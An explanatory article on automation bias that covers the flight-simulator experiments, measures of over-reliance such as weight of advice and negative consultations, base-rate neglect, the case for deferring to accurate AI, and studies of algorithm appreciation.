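# Automation bias: why people follow AI recommendations they know can be wrong

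## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants instead of checking it. For example, a moderator at a social media company reviews posts that an AI system has already labelled. One post quotes a slur to condemn it, but the system has wrongly labelled it "hate speech". The moderator sees the slur, accepts the label, and takes the post down. Without the label, she would have read to the end and left the post up.

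A person checking an AI system's labels can show automation bias without believing the system is infallible. Her employer may have told her that it gets one label in ten wrong, and she may have overruled it twice that morning. Such warnings protect people from the bias less than one would expect, and the early experiments on automation bias already included one.

Her mistake is a commission error, which means acting on a wrong recommendation. Automation bias also produces omission errors, where someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the same moderator scrolls past an obvious threat that has no label. Both terms came out of research on cockpits. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues gave pilots an engine fire and an automated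 checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots did so, even though their own instruments contradicted the advice, compared with a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist. For omission, the paper gives the hypothetical example of a pilot on autopilot who lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alert has sounded, though the altimeter clearly does not match the flight plan.

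### Bias, reliance, trust and complacency

Jovchevski and colleagues count following a wrong output as automation bias only if the person had evidence against it available, and someone trained for the job and making a proper effort could have recognised the contradiction. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction while the instruments show something else meets this condition, but a pilot with nothing else to go on does not. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. By that standard, a moderator whose quota gives her four seconds a post is not showing automation bias when she accepts a wrong label, because her employer has set her a job that nobody could do properly.

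The same philosophers then divide the remaining cases into weak automation bias, where the person never consults the contrary evidence, and strong automation bias, where she sees it and follows the system anyway. The classic definition, from Mosier and her colleagues in the 1990s, describes people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", which fits the weak form better than the strong one. Someone who finds a contradiction and still sides with the machine has searched for information but weighed it badly. It seems sensible to count both forms, since in both the person gives the output more weight than it deserves, but they may well need different explanations and remedies.

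Reliance means acting on a system's output. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish this behaviour from trust, which is the attitude of being willing to make oneself vulnerable because one expects good things of the other party. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system, but they also do so to save time or avoid trouble. Jovchevski and his co-authors cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable for predicting what a defendant would do. They still preferred to use them because a decision supported by a score carried less professional risk. A questionnaire about trust would have missed this reliance, since they had very little trust in the tools.

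Over-reliance is following an output that is wrong when one could have done better by judging for oneself. Under-reliance is rejecting an output that is right and deciding wrongly as a result. People often use "over-reliance" and "automation bias" interchangeably, but over-reliance is an event and automation bias is a tendency. If the moderator approves every label unread, her bias is at work on all of them, but she over-relies only on the one in ten that is wrong. When a system is very accurate, the bias can therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

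Complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated as separate, and proposed a single attention-based model of both. They found complacency in novices and experts alike, mainly when other tasks competed for the operator's attention, and simple practice did not remove it. Complacency and automation bias are hard to separate. An omission error usually looks like complacency, since the person was not watching, and Jovchevski et al. acknowledge that their weak automation bias also overlaps with complacency. A commission error is harder to attribute to reduced monitoring alone, because the person did attend to the recommendation.

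### The cockpit experiments

Mosier, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, developed the idea in a research programme that ran through much of the 1990s. Airlines and regulators had brought automation into cockpits to reduce human error. Mosier and Skitka suspected that the aids were also creating new kinds of errors that a pilot without them would not make.

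Showing that requires a comparison with pilots who have no aid. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, also of NASA Ames, published an experiment with an unaided group, though it used students in place of pilots. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), it was the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details.

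Eighty undergraduates used a simple flight simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and other buttons whenever gauges entered a red zone. There were 100 such events over eight sessions of just over eight minutes each. Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, a panel that announced events and recommended the response. It worked properly on 88 of the 100 events. On six it gave no alert, and on another six it recommended an action that the gauges or the map contradicted.

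The experimenters told the aided students that the aid could miss events and give faulty information, and that every other instrument was always right. So when the aid and a gauge disagreed, the correct policy was clearly to follow the gauge.

On the six events where the aid gave no prompt, the aided students missed an average of 2.44, or 41%, while the unaided students missed 0.18, or 3%. Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, which looks like an error, since her mean gives 59%. On the six events with a wrong prompt, the aided students followed it an average of 3.92 times, or 65%. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong prompts, and one student followed none.

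The aided students had apparently not forgotten the warning, since all of them recalled afterwards that the gauges were accurate. Only three of the 40 described the aid as completely reliable, and on average they underestimated the accuracy of its prompts, putting it at about 82% when the true figure was 94%. A typical student who pressed the button despite the gauge was therefore following a source she thought was right about four times in five over one she knew was always right.

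The aid still improved performance overall. Aided students responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events and unaided students to about 84, because the prompts helped on the 88 events where they were correct. This benefit is easy to overlook because the literature is mostly about failures. The harm was limited to a small set of events that unaided students hardly ever missed, but in a real cockpit, errors on a few events can matter more than the overall score.

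The group tested professional pilots as well as students, using simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. According to Aviation Today, the experimenters reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, then had the alerting system announce a fire that did not exist. Virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire an hour or so later, the same pilots answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running, so they knew the rule they had failed to follow. The experiment had no comparison group flying without the alert, but it is hard to imagine many pilots shutting down a healthy engine without one.

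Another experiment in Skitka's report tested whether people monitor an automated aid better in pairs. She had 144 students fly a shorter version of the simulation, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs, with both members of a pair responsible for monitoring. The pairs did no better than the students who flew alone. Putting the word "Verify" next to each of the aid's prompts didn't help either, and neither did telling students in training that they must verify every prompt. Students followed fewer wrong prompts when their training, minutes earlier, had explained omission and commission errors and said that people with automated aids tend to make them. These students still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong prompts (43%), compared with 3.84 for students with the ordinary training and 3.31 for those told to verify. They made no fewer omission errors.

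### Counting wrong outputs that people accept

Calling the moderator's decision automation bias assumes that she would have left the post up if she had seen no label. Nobody can observe this directly, because she can't judge the same post fresh both with and without the label. Researchers use substitutes for that comparison, and a percentage for "automation bias" can mean quite different things depending on which one they used.

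The crudest measure is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted. The 65% from the flight simulator is a rate of this kind. It is easy to calculate, and a company could do so from its own logs if someone later established the right answers. But it doesn't include a comparison with people working unaided. Suppose moderators accept 40 of 100 wrong labels. If a second team sees the same 100 posts without labels and makes the same wrong call on 35 of them, the system accounts for about five of the 40 mistakes. If the second team gets only two wrong, the system accounts for nearly all of them. The acceptance rate is 40% in both cases. The first case is plausible, because the posts a classifier gets wrong may well be the ones people get wrong too.

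This gap matters less in the simulator. An unaided student had no reason to press anything when a gauge was in its normal range, and Skitka points out that a commission error is logically possible only when there is an aid to follow. Her totals add up only if the unaided group gets full marks on those six events. That is a fair assumption for gauges with a clearly marked red zone, but it would be a poor one for a borderline post or a blurry scan.

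Some experiments compare people's accuracy when the advice is right with their accuracy when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings. The radiologists did far worse on the images with a wrong suggestion. The effect is so large that some of it is surely bias. But right advice also makes people more accurate than they would be alone, so the gap includes both the harm from wrong advice and the help from right advice. It therefore overstates the harm, and we can't tell by how much from this comparison alone.

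There is even less evidence from outside the laboratory. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases where AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. They had three language models label each report for over-reliance and accepted a label only when all three agreed. The yearly number of over-reliance incidents has grown as AI has spread, and they have made up a sustained share of the total. These reports show that over-reliance also happens outside simulators, but they can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody files a report when a person accepts an output unchecked and it turns out to be fine.

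### Weight of advice

Where the answer is a number, psychologists have a finer instrument. In a judge-advisor system, an experimental design from research on how people take advice, a person gives an estimate, receives advice and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is how far the person moved towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the advice and the first estimate:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

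Suppose someone first estimates 60, receives advice of 80 and settles on 75. She moved 15 of the 20 points toward the advice, so her weight of advice is 15/20 = 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way toward the advice on average, so 0.75 is high.

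It is not necessarily a mistake, though. If the true answer is 78, her error fell from 18 to 3. If it is 60, her first estimate was exactly right and her revised one is off by 15. The weight of advice is 0.75 either way, because the formula measures how far she moved toward the advice and doesn't include the true answer. Identifying bias also requires knowing how accurate the advice was and how accurate the person was without it.

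The formula divides by zero when the advice equals the first estimate, so researchers drop the cases in which the person and the adviser already agreed. When the two are very close, small adjustments can produce extreme values. For example, a first estimate of 60, advice of 61 and a final answer of 63 give a weight of 3. The weight is negative when someone moves away from the advice. Many researchers clip all values to the range from 0 to 1, which can skew the average.

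Rosbach and her co-authors use a variant that always falls between 0 and 1. It divides the size of the person's shift by the sum of that shift and the remaining distance between the final answer and the advice. For a first estimate of 60, advice of 80 and a final answer of 75, the result is 15/(15 + 5), again 0.75. But a final answer of 90, which overshoots the advice, also gives 30/(30 + 10) = 0.75. Someone who moves away from the advice, to 50, scores 0.25, as if she had gone a quarter of the way towards it. Because the variant can't distinguish these cases from a partial move towards the advice, they also fit a regression, which treats the final answer as a weighted mix of the first estimate and the advice and finds the weights that best match everyone's answers at once.

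### Right before the advice, wrong after it

Ideally, a study would count cases like the moderator's, in which a person starts with the right answer, sees a wrong output and switches to a wrong answer. Researchers in medicine call this a negative consultation. Identifying one requires the person's first and final answers and the correct answer. This measure comes closer than the others to showing that the aid caused the error.

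Rosbach and colleagues, for example, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again, this time with a working AI model's estimate in view, which gave 560 aided estimates. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage. That threshold matters for a common kind of DNA test.

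Jovchevski and his co-authors report that the experts switched from their own side of the line to the AI's in 67 cases. The switch corrected an error in 29 of them. In the other 38, called negative consultations, an expert who had been right at first adopted the AI's wrong answer. The "7% automation bias rate" in the paper's abstract is these 38 cases out of 560.

The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, not of the AI's wrong outputs. It includes estimates where the AI was right and estimates where the expert was already wrong. A negative consultation could not occur in either case, so the rate must be higher among the estimates where it could. The figure also depends on how often the AI errs, so a more accurate model would lower it even if the experts treated advice the same way. The 38 harmful switches behind the 7% also make up 57% of all switches, a figure that sounds much more alarming.

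The threshold can also count small errors and miss large ones. If an expert goes from 28% to 24% when the truth is 30%, that counts as a negative consultation, but going from 80% to 35% when the truth is 80% does not, though the estimate worsens far more. This may be why the experts in the study lost slightly more than they gained when they switched to the AI's side of the threshold, even though their estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI than without it.

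Estimates of tumour cells made by eye are also known to vary a lot, and the same expert looking at the same slide two weeks later might land on the other side of 25% unaided. The study had no group that made both estimates without help, so some of the 38, and some of the 29, could be ordinary variation that happened to move towards the AI's answer. Asking for the second answer straight after the first would reduce this. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, compared each reader's answers before and after AI feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points in cases where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points in cases where it was wrong. Reporting these cases separately avoids the denominator problem, though a net change still lets one reader's recovery cancel another's mistake.

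Participants in a judge-advisor experiment commit to an answer before they see the advice, which a moderator whose queue is already labelled never does. Deciding first may well make participants harder to sway. If so, these designs understate the bias in workplaces where the machine's answer comes first.

Weight of advice, acceptance rates and negative consultations also don't capture omission errors, such as the threat the moderator never noticed. When the system gives no alert, there is no advice to move towards and no output to accept. Omission errors can be measured with the 1999 comparison, in which some people have the aid and others don't, and researchers count what each group misses.

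## When following an adviser that errs is a mistake

The moderator who took down the post may well have known that the system makes mistakes, but that alone wouldn't have told her whether this particular label was wrong. If she had nothing else to go on, accepting it would have been the sensible choice.

"Knowing that it makes mistakes" can mean three things. Someone may know the system's average error rate, that it erred in an earlier case, or that this particular output is wrong. Only the last is enough to decide whether to follow this output. If the system errs one time in ten, an output is probably right when the moderator knows nothing else about it. An earlier error mostly just changes the average. If a system has been right in 90 of 100 cases and then errs once more, its record drops from 90% to 89%. An earlier error matters more when that case resembles the current one. If both of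 the labels the moderator overruled were on posts that quoted a slur to condemn it, she has good reason to distrust the next label on such a post. But she has to read the post to recognize that it is one of those.

In experiments that disclose an adviser's past prediction errors, participants still don't know whether its next prediction is wrong. By contrast, the students in the 1999 flight simulator could see from the gauges which prompts were wrong.

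### Catching errors without rejecting right answers

Take an AI that answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 of them right. How well its users do depends on which outputs they override:

| What the person does | Wrong outputs overridden (of 10) | Right outputs overridden (of 90) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every output | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Overrides mostly wrong outputs | 6 | 4 | 92 |
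| Overrides mostly right outputs | 3 | 9 | 84 |
| Overrides ten outputs at random | 1 | 9 | 82 |

Overriding a wrong output gains a correct decision and overriding a right one loses a correct decision, so overriding raises a person's score only if more than half of the overrides are of wrong outputs. The person who scores 84 has some skill, since she overrides 30% of the wrong outputs and only 10% of the right ones. But the AI gives nine right outputs for every wrong one, so she would have to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, and she is only three times as likely. With an AI that was right 99 times in 100, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely.

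Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, criticise the widely accepted rule that people should rely on an AI about as often as it is right. The rule ignores which outputs people follow. In the table, the person who scores 92 and the one who overrides at random both follow 90 outputs out of 100, but their scores differ by ten points. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people accept the AI's answer from how well they choose when to accept it. It compares a person with an ideal decision-maker who accepts the AI's answer just as often but picks the best cases for it, so any shortfall comes from picking the wrong cases. The most important ability is to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, which is how *From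 Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines "appropriate reliance".

People can be quite bad at judging when to override an adviser. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. They made the right decision about 64% of the time, so they would have done about 11 percentage points better by always following the AI. They overrode about 39% of the wrong outputs and 28% of the right ones, which shows some skill, but not nearly enough to improve on an adviser that was right three times as often as it was wrong. The experiment had no group without the AI, so we can't tell whether people did better with the advice than they would have alone.

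Some participants saw the AI's overall advice along with explanations and its separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications. They were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only the overall advice. But they overrode the AI less often when it was wrong, 35.4% of the time compared with 43.8%. They did better overall because they followed more of the advice, good and bad, so a researcher who measured only over-reliance would have judged the fuller display to be worse.

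### Naive advice weighting

To pick out the wrong outputs, a person usually has to know something the system doesn't. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied how people use such private information when they adjust an algorithm's forecasts. They proposed that people use "naive advice weighting", which means they take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and keep the weight constant whether or not they know anything useful.

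A bakery manager might always bake the amount halfway between her own estimate and an algorithm's, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. On Tuesday the algorithm predicts sales of 100 loaves and she has a vague feeling that it will be 80, so she bakes 90. Her feeling added no information, and she should have baked 100. On Wednesday the algorithm again predicts 100, but she knows that the council is closing the street, which is not in the algorithm's data. She expects to sell 40 and bakes 70. The same weight makes her follow the algorithm too little on Tuesday and far too much on Wednesday. A researcher who looked only at her average weight would conclude that she takes advice in moderation and miss both errors.

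In the researchers' first experiment, participants saw an algorithm's predictions while predicting demand for 20 products. As expected, they tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by between 20% and 61%. In a second experiment, showing participants the algorithm's input features cut the error by 25%, even though they still couldn't see how the algorithm worked. In a third, the researchers steered participants away from averaging and towards departing from the algorithm only when their private information gave them reason to, which cut the error by 34%.

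These results suggest why a general warning may do little good. If the bakery manager hears that the algorithm is often wrong, she may lower the weight she gives it to 0.3. That helps on Wednesday but hurts on Tuesday, and most days are like Tuesday. To tell the two kinds of day apart, she needs to know what the algorithm has left out.

People also overestimate how much they know. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident about their own information. Overconfidence may also partly explain a result in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), which studied repeated personal finance decisions. Participants who considered themselves expert accepted less of the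 AI's advice as the experiment went on, although all of it was appropriate. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right, so they can't have been reacting to feedback about errors. The researchers attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the advice with one's own judgement.

Another difficulty is that a person's information often overlaps with the system's. If a radiologist and an AI both react to the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is worth less than it appears. In the formal model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), the benefit of an AI's advice depends partly on how much information it adds to what the person already has. Radiologists seem to get this wrong in practice. In a working paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal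 and three co-authors found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own information and failed to allow for the overlap.

### Is over-reliance a form of base-rate neglect?

Underweighting the AI can't explain why people follow outputs that are wrong. Mikhaylova and colleagues suggest that over-reliance is a form of base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is in general when judging how likely it is in a particular case. They start from Bayes' rule. If H is the hypothesis that a patient has a disease, and E is the AI's answer "yes", then

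p(H | E) = recall × p(H) / [recall × p(H) + FPR × (1 − p(H))]

Here p(H) is the base rate, recall is the share of sick patients for whom the AI answers "yes", and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of healthy patients for whom it answers "yes". A user who neglects the base rate leaves p(H) out of the calculation. She may take the recall as the probability that the patient is sick, or assume that, before the AI answers, the patient is equally likely to be sick or healthy.

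Breast cancer screening shows how large the mistake can be. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives a base rate of 1%, a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive. Another 99 test positive without having cancer. So only 8 of the 107 women who test positive have cancer, or about 7%. Someone who confuses this probability with the recall will say 80%, and someone who starts from even odds will say 89%.

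An AI with these rates would give the right result for 899 of the 1,000 women, almost the same overall accuracy as the AI in the table. A doctor could know its error rate exactly and still trust a positive result far too much. The same can happen in any search for something rare, such as hate speech on a large platform.

That is a strength of the account, because it explains how well-informed people can rely too much on AI. But Mikhaylova and colleagues proposed it without testing it, and it can't cover every case. Among the same 1,000 women, 893 test negative, and 891 of those results are right. Someone who ignored the base rate and started from even odds would think a negative result had only an 82% chance of being right. So base-rate neglect makes people trust the AI too much when it reports something rare and too little when it reports something common.

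The account doesn't fit the flight simulator well either. The students ignored a gauge, which is evidence about the case at hand, not about how often engines fail. Mikhaylova and colleagues sometimes use "prior probability" to mean any relevant background information that a user fails to consider. With this broader meaning, the account does fit the simulator, but it then mostly restates what automation bias is.

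Von Felten and colleagues came closer to testing this. They asked 46 people to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The instructions made clear that dengue was very rare in Europe. Each person used two AIs, one of which the researchers had trained on far too many dengue cases. Both AIs were right in half of the cases shown. The AI trained on too much dengue shifted participants' answers towards dengue, and over time they chose dengue more often even before seeing the advice. But they mostly stopped listening to this AI. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched only 12% of the time on average, compared with 55% for the other AI. Before any advice, they also chose dengue less often than the common cold, so they had not simply ignored its rarity. The sample was small and the base-rate analyses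 were exploratory, but base-rate neglect seems to be at most one part of over-reliance.

### The case for always deferring

If following every recommendation gives 90 correct decisions and many people who try to do better get 84, perhaps they should just follow the adviser. Philosophers have made this argument about human experts, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies it to AI as the "track-record argument". According to this argument, if an adviser reliably outperforms you, you will be right most often if you replace your own reasons with its verdicts, because mixing in your own view lowers your accuracy.

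Considerable evidence supports the track-record argument. Collins writes in *Human-AI collaboration* that research on statistical prediction commonly finds that a good algorithm improves a person's performance, but the two together still do worse than the algorithm alone. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The argument seems right for someone who can't tell the AI's good outputs from its bad ones and who cares only about the number of correct answers.

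But some errors do more harm than others. Suppose the person who scores 84 catches three errors that would each have done 20 times as much harm as one of her nine needless overrides. She then prevents 60 units of harm and causes nine, so she is right to keep checking even though she gets fewer answers correct.

An average can also hide poor performance for one group. If eight of the AI's ten errors fall on 16 posts written in one dialect, it is right on only half of those posts but about 98% of the other 84. Deferring to it on those 16 posts is no better than tossing a coin, and people who write in that dialect bear most of its mistakes.

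People who rely on the same system can also make the same errors. A hundred moderators judging alone will make different mistakes, some of which a colleague may catch, but if all hundred defer to one system, they will all make the same mistake on the same kind of post. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that when many organisations buy the same AI, shared over-reliance can turn its failures into widespread disruption.

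Lange argues that people should defer to a proven system by default, but hold back when the question lies outside the domain where it was validated, when it shows systematic bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when they have evidence the system probably did not consider. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people.

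## The You, Yang and Li experiments: following advice after its errors are disclosed

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people usually follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm than when they think the same advice comes from other people. They named this preference algorithm appreciation. It contradicted a long-held assumption among researchers who study judgement that people distrust algorithms. That assumption goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who reported in 1954 that experts were sceptical of evidence that simple formulas predicted better than they did. However, participants in the 2019 study knew nothing about how well the algorithm had performed. You, Yang and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic versus Human Advice*, showed people the adviser's past errors to find out whether the preference would persist.

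### Identical advice under two labels

Earlier experiments had often compared a computer with a doctor, or with the participant's own judgement. A patient who prefers the doctor may reasonably think the doctor knows more. People who prefer their own guess to an algorithm's may also prefer it to anyone else's, since people generally give advice too little weight. Logg and colleagues ruled out both explanations by giving everyone the same number and changing only the label that said whether it came from people or an algorithm. Both labels were true because the number was an average of many earlier participants' estimates, and averaging is a very simple algorithm.

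In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, which the researchers attributed either to an algorithm or to participants in a past experiment, and guessed again. The average weight of advice (the share of the distance from their first guess to the estimate that people moved) was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the past-participants label. Someone who first guessed 183 pounds would typically have come down to 174 with the algorithm label and 177 with the past-participants label. The man weighed 164 pounds, so both groups would have done better to move further.

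The preference also appeared in tasks that seem less suited to calculation, such as predicting how attractive and funny one stranger would find another:

| What participants estimated | Participants | Weight of advice, algorithm label | Weight of advice, human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Next week's chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
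| The same man's weight, with one other person as the human adviser | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In the last of these experiments, another 52 people chose which adviser to hear from, and 39 of them chose the algorithm.

Other researchers did not expect this result. Logg and her co-authors recruited 119 academics through personal requests and the mailing list of a society for research on judgement. They showed the academics the materials from the dating experiment and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the academics expected the human label to win by 0.14, but the algorithm label had won by nearly as much.

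When the researchers asked 226 people to define "algorithm", 82% gave a roughly correct answer, describing a calculation, a step-by-step procedure or a formula, so not knowing what the word meant probably doesn't explain why it impressed people.

### Choosing against one's own estimate, and expertise

The preference for algorithms was weaker when the alternative was a person's own judgment. In one experiment, 403 people were about to estimate how a US state ranked by its number of departing airline passengers. Before they saw any information about the state, they chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the choice was between a statistical model and another participant, 88% chose the model, but only 66% did when the alternative was themselves. Participants also rated their own estimate as more likely to be accurate than another participant's, though they had no obvious reason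 to. Some of what earlier researchers interpreted as distrust of algorithms may therefore have been people's high opinion of their own judgment.

Two thirds of people staked their whole bonus on a model, yet people in the photograph experiment moved, on average, less than halfway towards the algorithm's estimate. The tasks differed, and the people staking a bonus had not yet made an estimate of their own. People may find it easier to let a model decide than to abandon an answer they have already given.

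The preference for algorithmic advice also depended on expertise. Logg and colleagues compared 301 people recruited online with 70 professionals who worked in US national security, many of whom made forecasts as part of their job. Everyone guessed the man's weight again and forecast three events, including whether the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. As before, the online group gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm, but the professionals gave little weight to any advice.

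This seems to have made the professionals less accurate. They did worse than the amateurs when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, but about as well when it was labeled as coming from people. That comparison rests on only three questions, though, and on one of them the advice was badly off, giving a 12% chance to an event that happened. The evidence that the professionals stuck to their own views is stronger than the evidence that doing so made them worse forecasters in general.

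### Average errors and lists of errors

You, Yang and Li ran five experiments in which people received identical advice from either an algorithm or humans. According to the paper's abstract, participants largely showed algorithm appreciation because they trusted the algorithm more than the human adviser. The researchers also varied whether and how participants saw the adviser's past performance.

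They disclosed the adviser's prediction errors in two formats, an "aggregated" summary and a more detailed "elaborated" version. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people's views of their own competence affect their reliance on AI, describes the elaborated format as a series of numbers instead of an average. For example, if an adviser's last four estimates were off by 3, 15, 6 and 8 points, an aggregated format would report an average error of 8, and an elaborated one would list all four errors.

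When participants saw the errors in aggregate, neither their extra trust in the algorithm nor their extra reliance on it fell. The elaborated format did reduce algorithm appreciation, but the abstract doesn't give the size of the effect, so the format may have reduced the preference slightly or nearly eliminated it. The aggregated format may also have caused a drop too small for the experiment to detect.

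Participants may have been rational to keep preferring the algorithm after hearing about its mistakes, because the errors could have been smaller than they expected. Someone who assumed the algorithm was usually off by 12 points, and then learned that its average error was 8, should follow it more.

The result is also easy to misread, because algorithm appreciation is a difference between two weights. It can stay the same while people follow the algorithm less, and it can fall while they follow it just as much. The first row of this table uses the weights from the photograph experiment, and the others are invented:

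| Situation | Weight on the algorithm | Weight on people | Algorithm appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors shown | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Both weights fall by 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Both weights fall by a third | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Only the weight on people rises | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Participants copy every adviser exactly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

In the second row, a researcher would correctly report that disclosing errors did not reduce algorithm appreciation, even though people had become more cautious about the algorithm. So the finding on aggregated errors shows that people still followed the algorithm more than the human adviser after disclosure, but it doesn't by itself show that they followed the algorithm as closely as before.

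The fourth row is also a realistic possibility. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, a working paper on managers, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla predicted that people would rely more on a human adviser after seeing a high but imperfect accuracy rate, but that the effect on their reliance on an algorithm would be more complicated. This makes sense if people start with a lower opinion of the human and seeing the accuracy rate corrects it.

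### Why a list might have a different effect

You, Yang and Li offer greater cognitive load as a plausible explanation for why the elaborated format reduced appreciation. A person working through a series of past errors would have less attention left for the advice itself.

The explanation works only if load reduces the weight on the algorithm by more than the weight on the other adviser. If load lowered both weights by the same amount, appreciation would not change, as in the second row of the table. The algorithm's weight would fall by more if load cut both weights by the same proportion, as in the third row, or if people needed some spare attention to act on their belief that the algorithm was better.

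Another explanation, which doesn't involve overload, is that people may follow the algorithm less because the list shows them that it is sometimes far off, which they can't learn from the average. In the invented example, the list includes an error of 15 points, nearly twice the average. If people expect algorithms to be consistent and humans to have bad days, one large error should also reduce their reliance on an algorithm more than their reliance on a human.

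An experiment could test whether cognitive load or the large error reduces algorithm appreciation. If load is responsible, a distracting second task should reduce appreciation even when people see only the average. If the large error is responsible, a list of four errors all close to 8 should not reduce it, even though the list takes as long to read as one with a large error. A company that wants its staff to use an AI's record sensibly should simplify the record if load is the problem, but simplifying it would hide useful information if the staff were reacting to the large errors.

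### People who enjoy thinking preferred the algorithm more

A common explanation for automation bias is that people are lazy thinkers who accept the machine's answer to avoid the effort of checking it. If this also explained algorithm appreciation, the preference for algorithmic advice should be strongest among people with a low need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys and seeks effortful thinking.

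You and colleagues found the opposite: people with a lower need for cognition showed less algorithm appreciation. Logg and colleagues found a similar pattern in the photograph experiment, where they gave participants a short test of how comfortable they were with numbers. Those who scored higher gave more weight to the advice when it was labeled as an algorithm's, though the correlation was modest (0.21). There was no such relationship when the advice was labeled as a person's.

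These results suggest that the preference for algorithms rests partly on a considered belief. People who think about the task may conclude that algorithms are good at estimating numbers, which is reasonable given how often simple statistical models have beaten expert judgement. If they don't think about it, they may hardly notice where the advice came from.

These results do not rule out lazy thinking as a cause of automation bias. The participants in the last row of the table copy any adviser without thinking, so they repeat all of their adviser's errors. Yet they show no algorithm appreciation, because they would copy a person just as readily. People who dislike effort could therefore show low algorithm appreciation either because they ignore all advice or because they accept all of it. To find out which, researchers would have to give them wrong advice that they could recognize as wrong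 and count how often they did.

### Following an algorithm more, but still too little

Algorithm appreciation means giving an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. People may give a person's advice far too little weight, so algorithm appreciation is not the same as automation bias.

Logg and her co-authors measured this directly in a further experiment with 671 participants. They told some participants that the advice came from one person, chosen at random from a pool of 314, and told others that it came from an algorithm based on the estimates of all 314. Here the two advisers did differ in quality, and the ideal weights are known. Participants should usually average their own guess with one other person's, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. They should give the combined judgement of 314 people a weight of about 1, because their own guess adds almost nothing to it.

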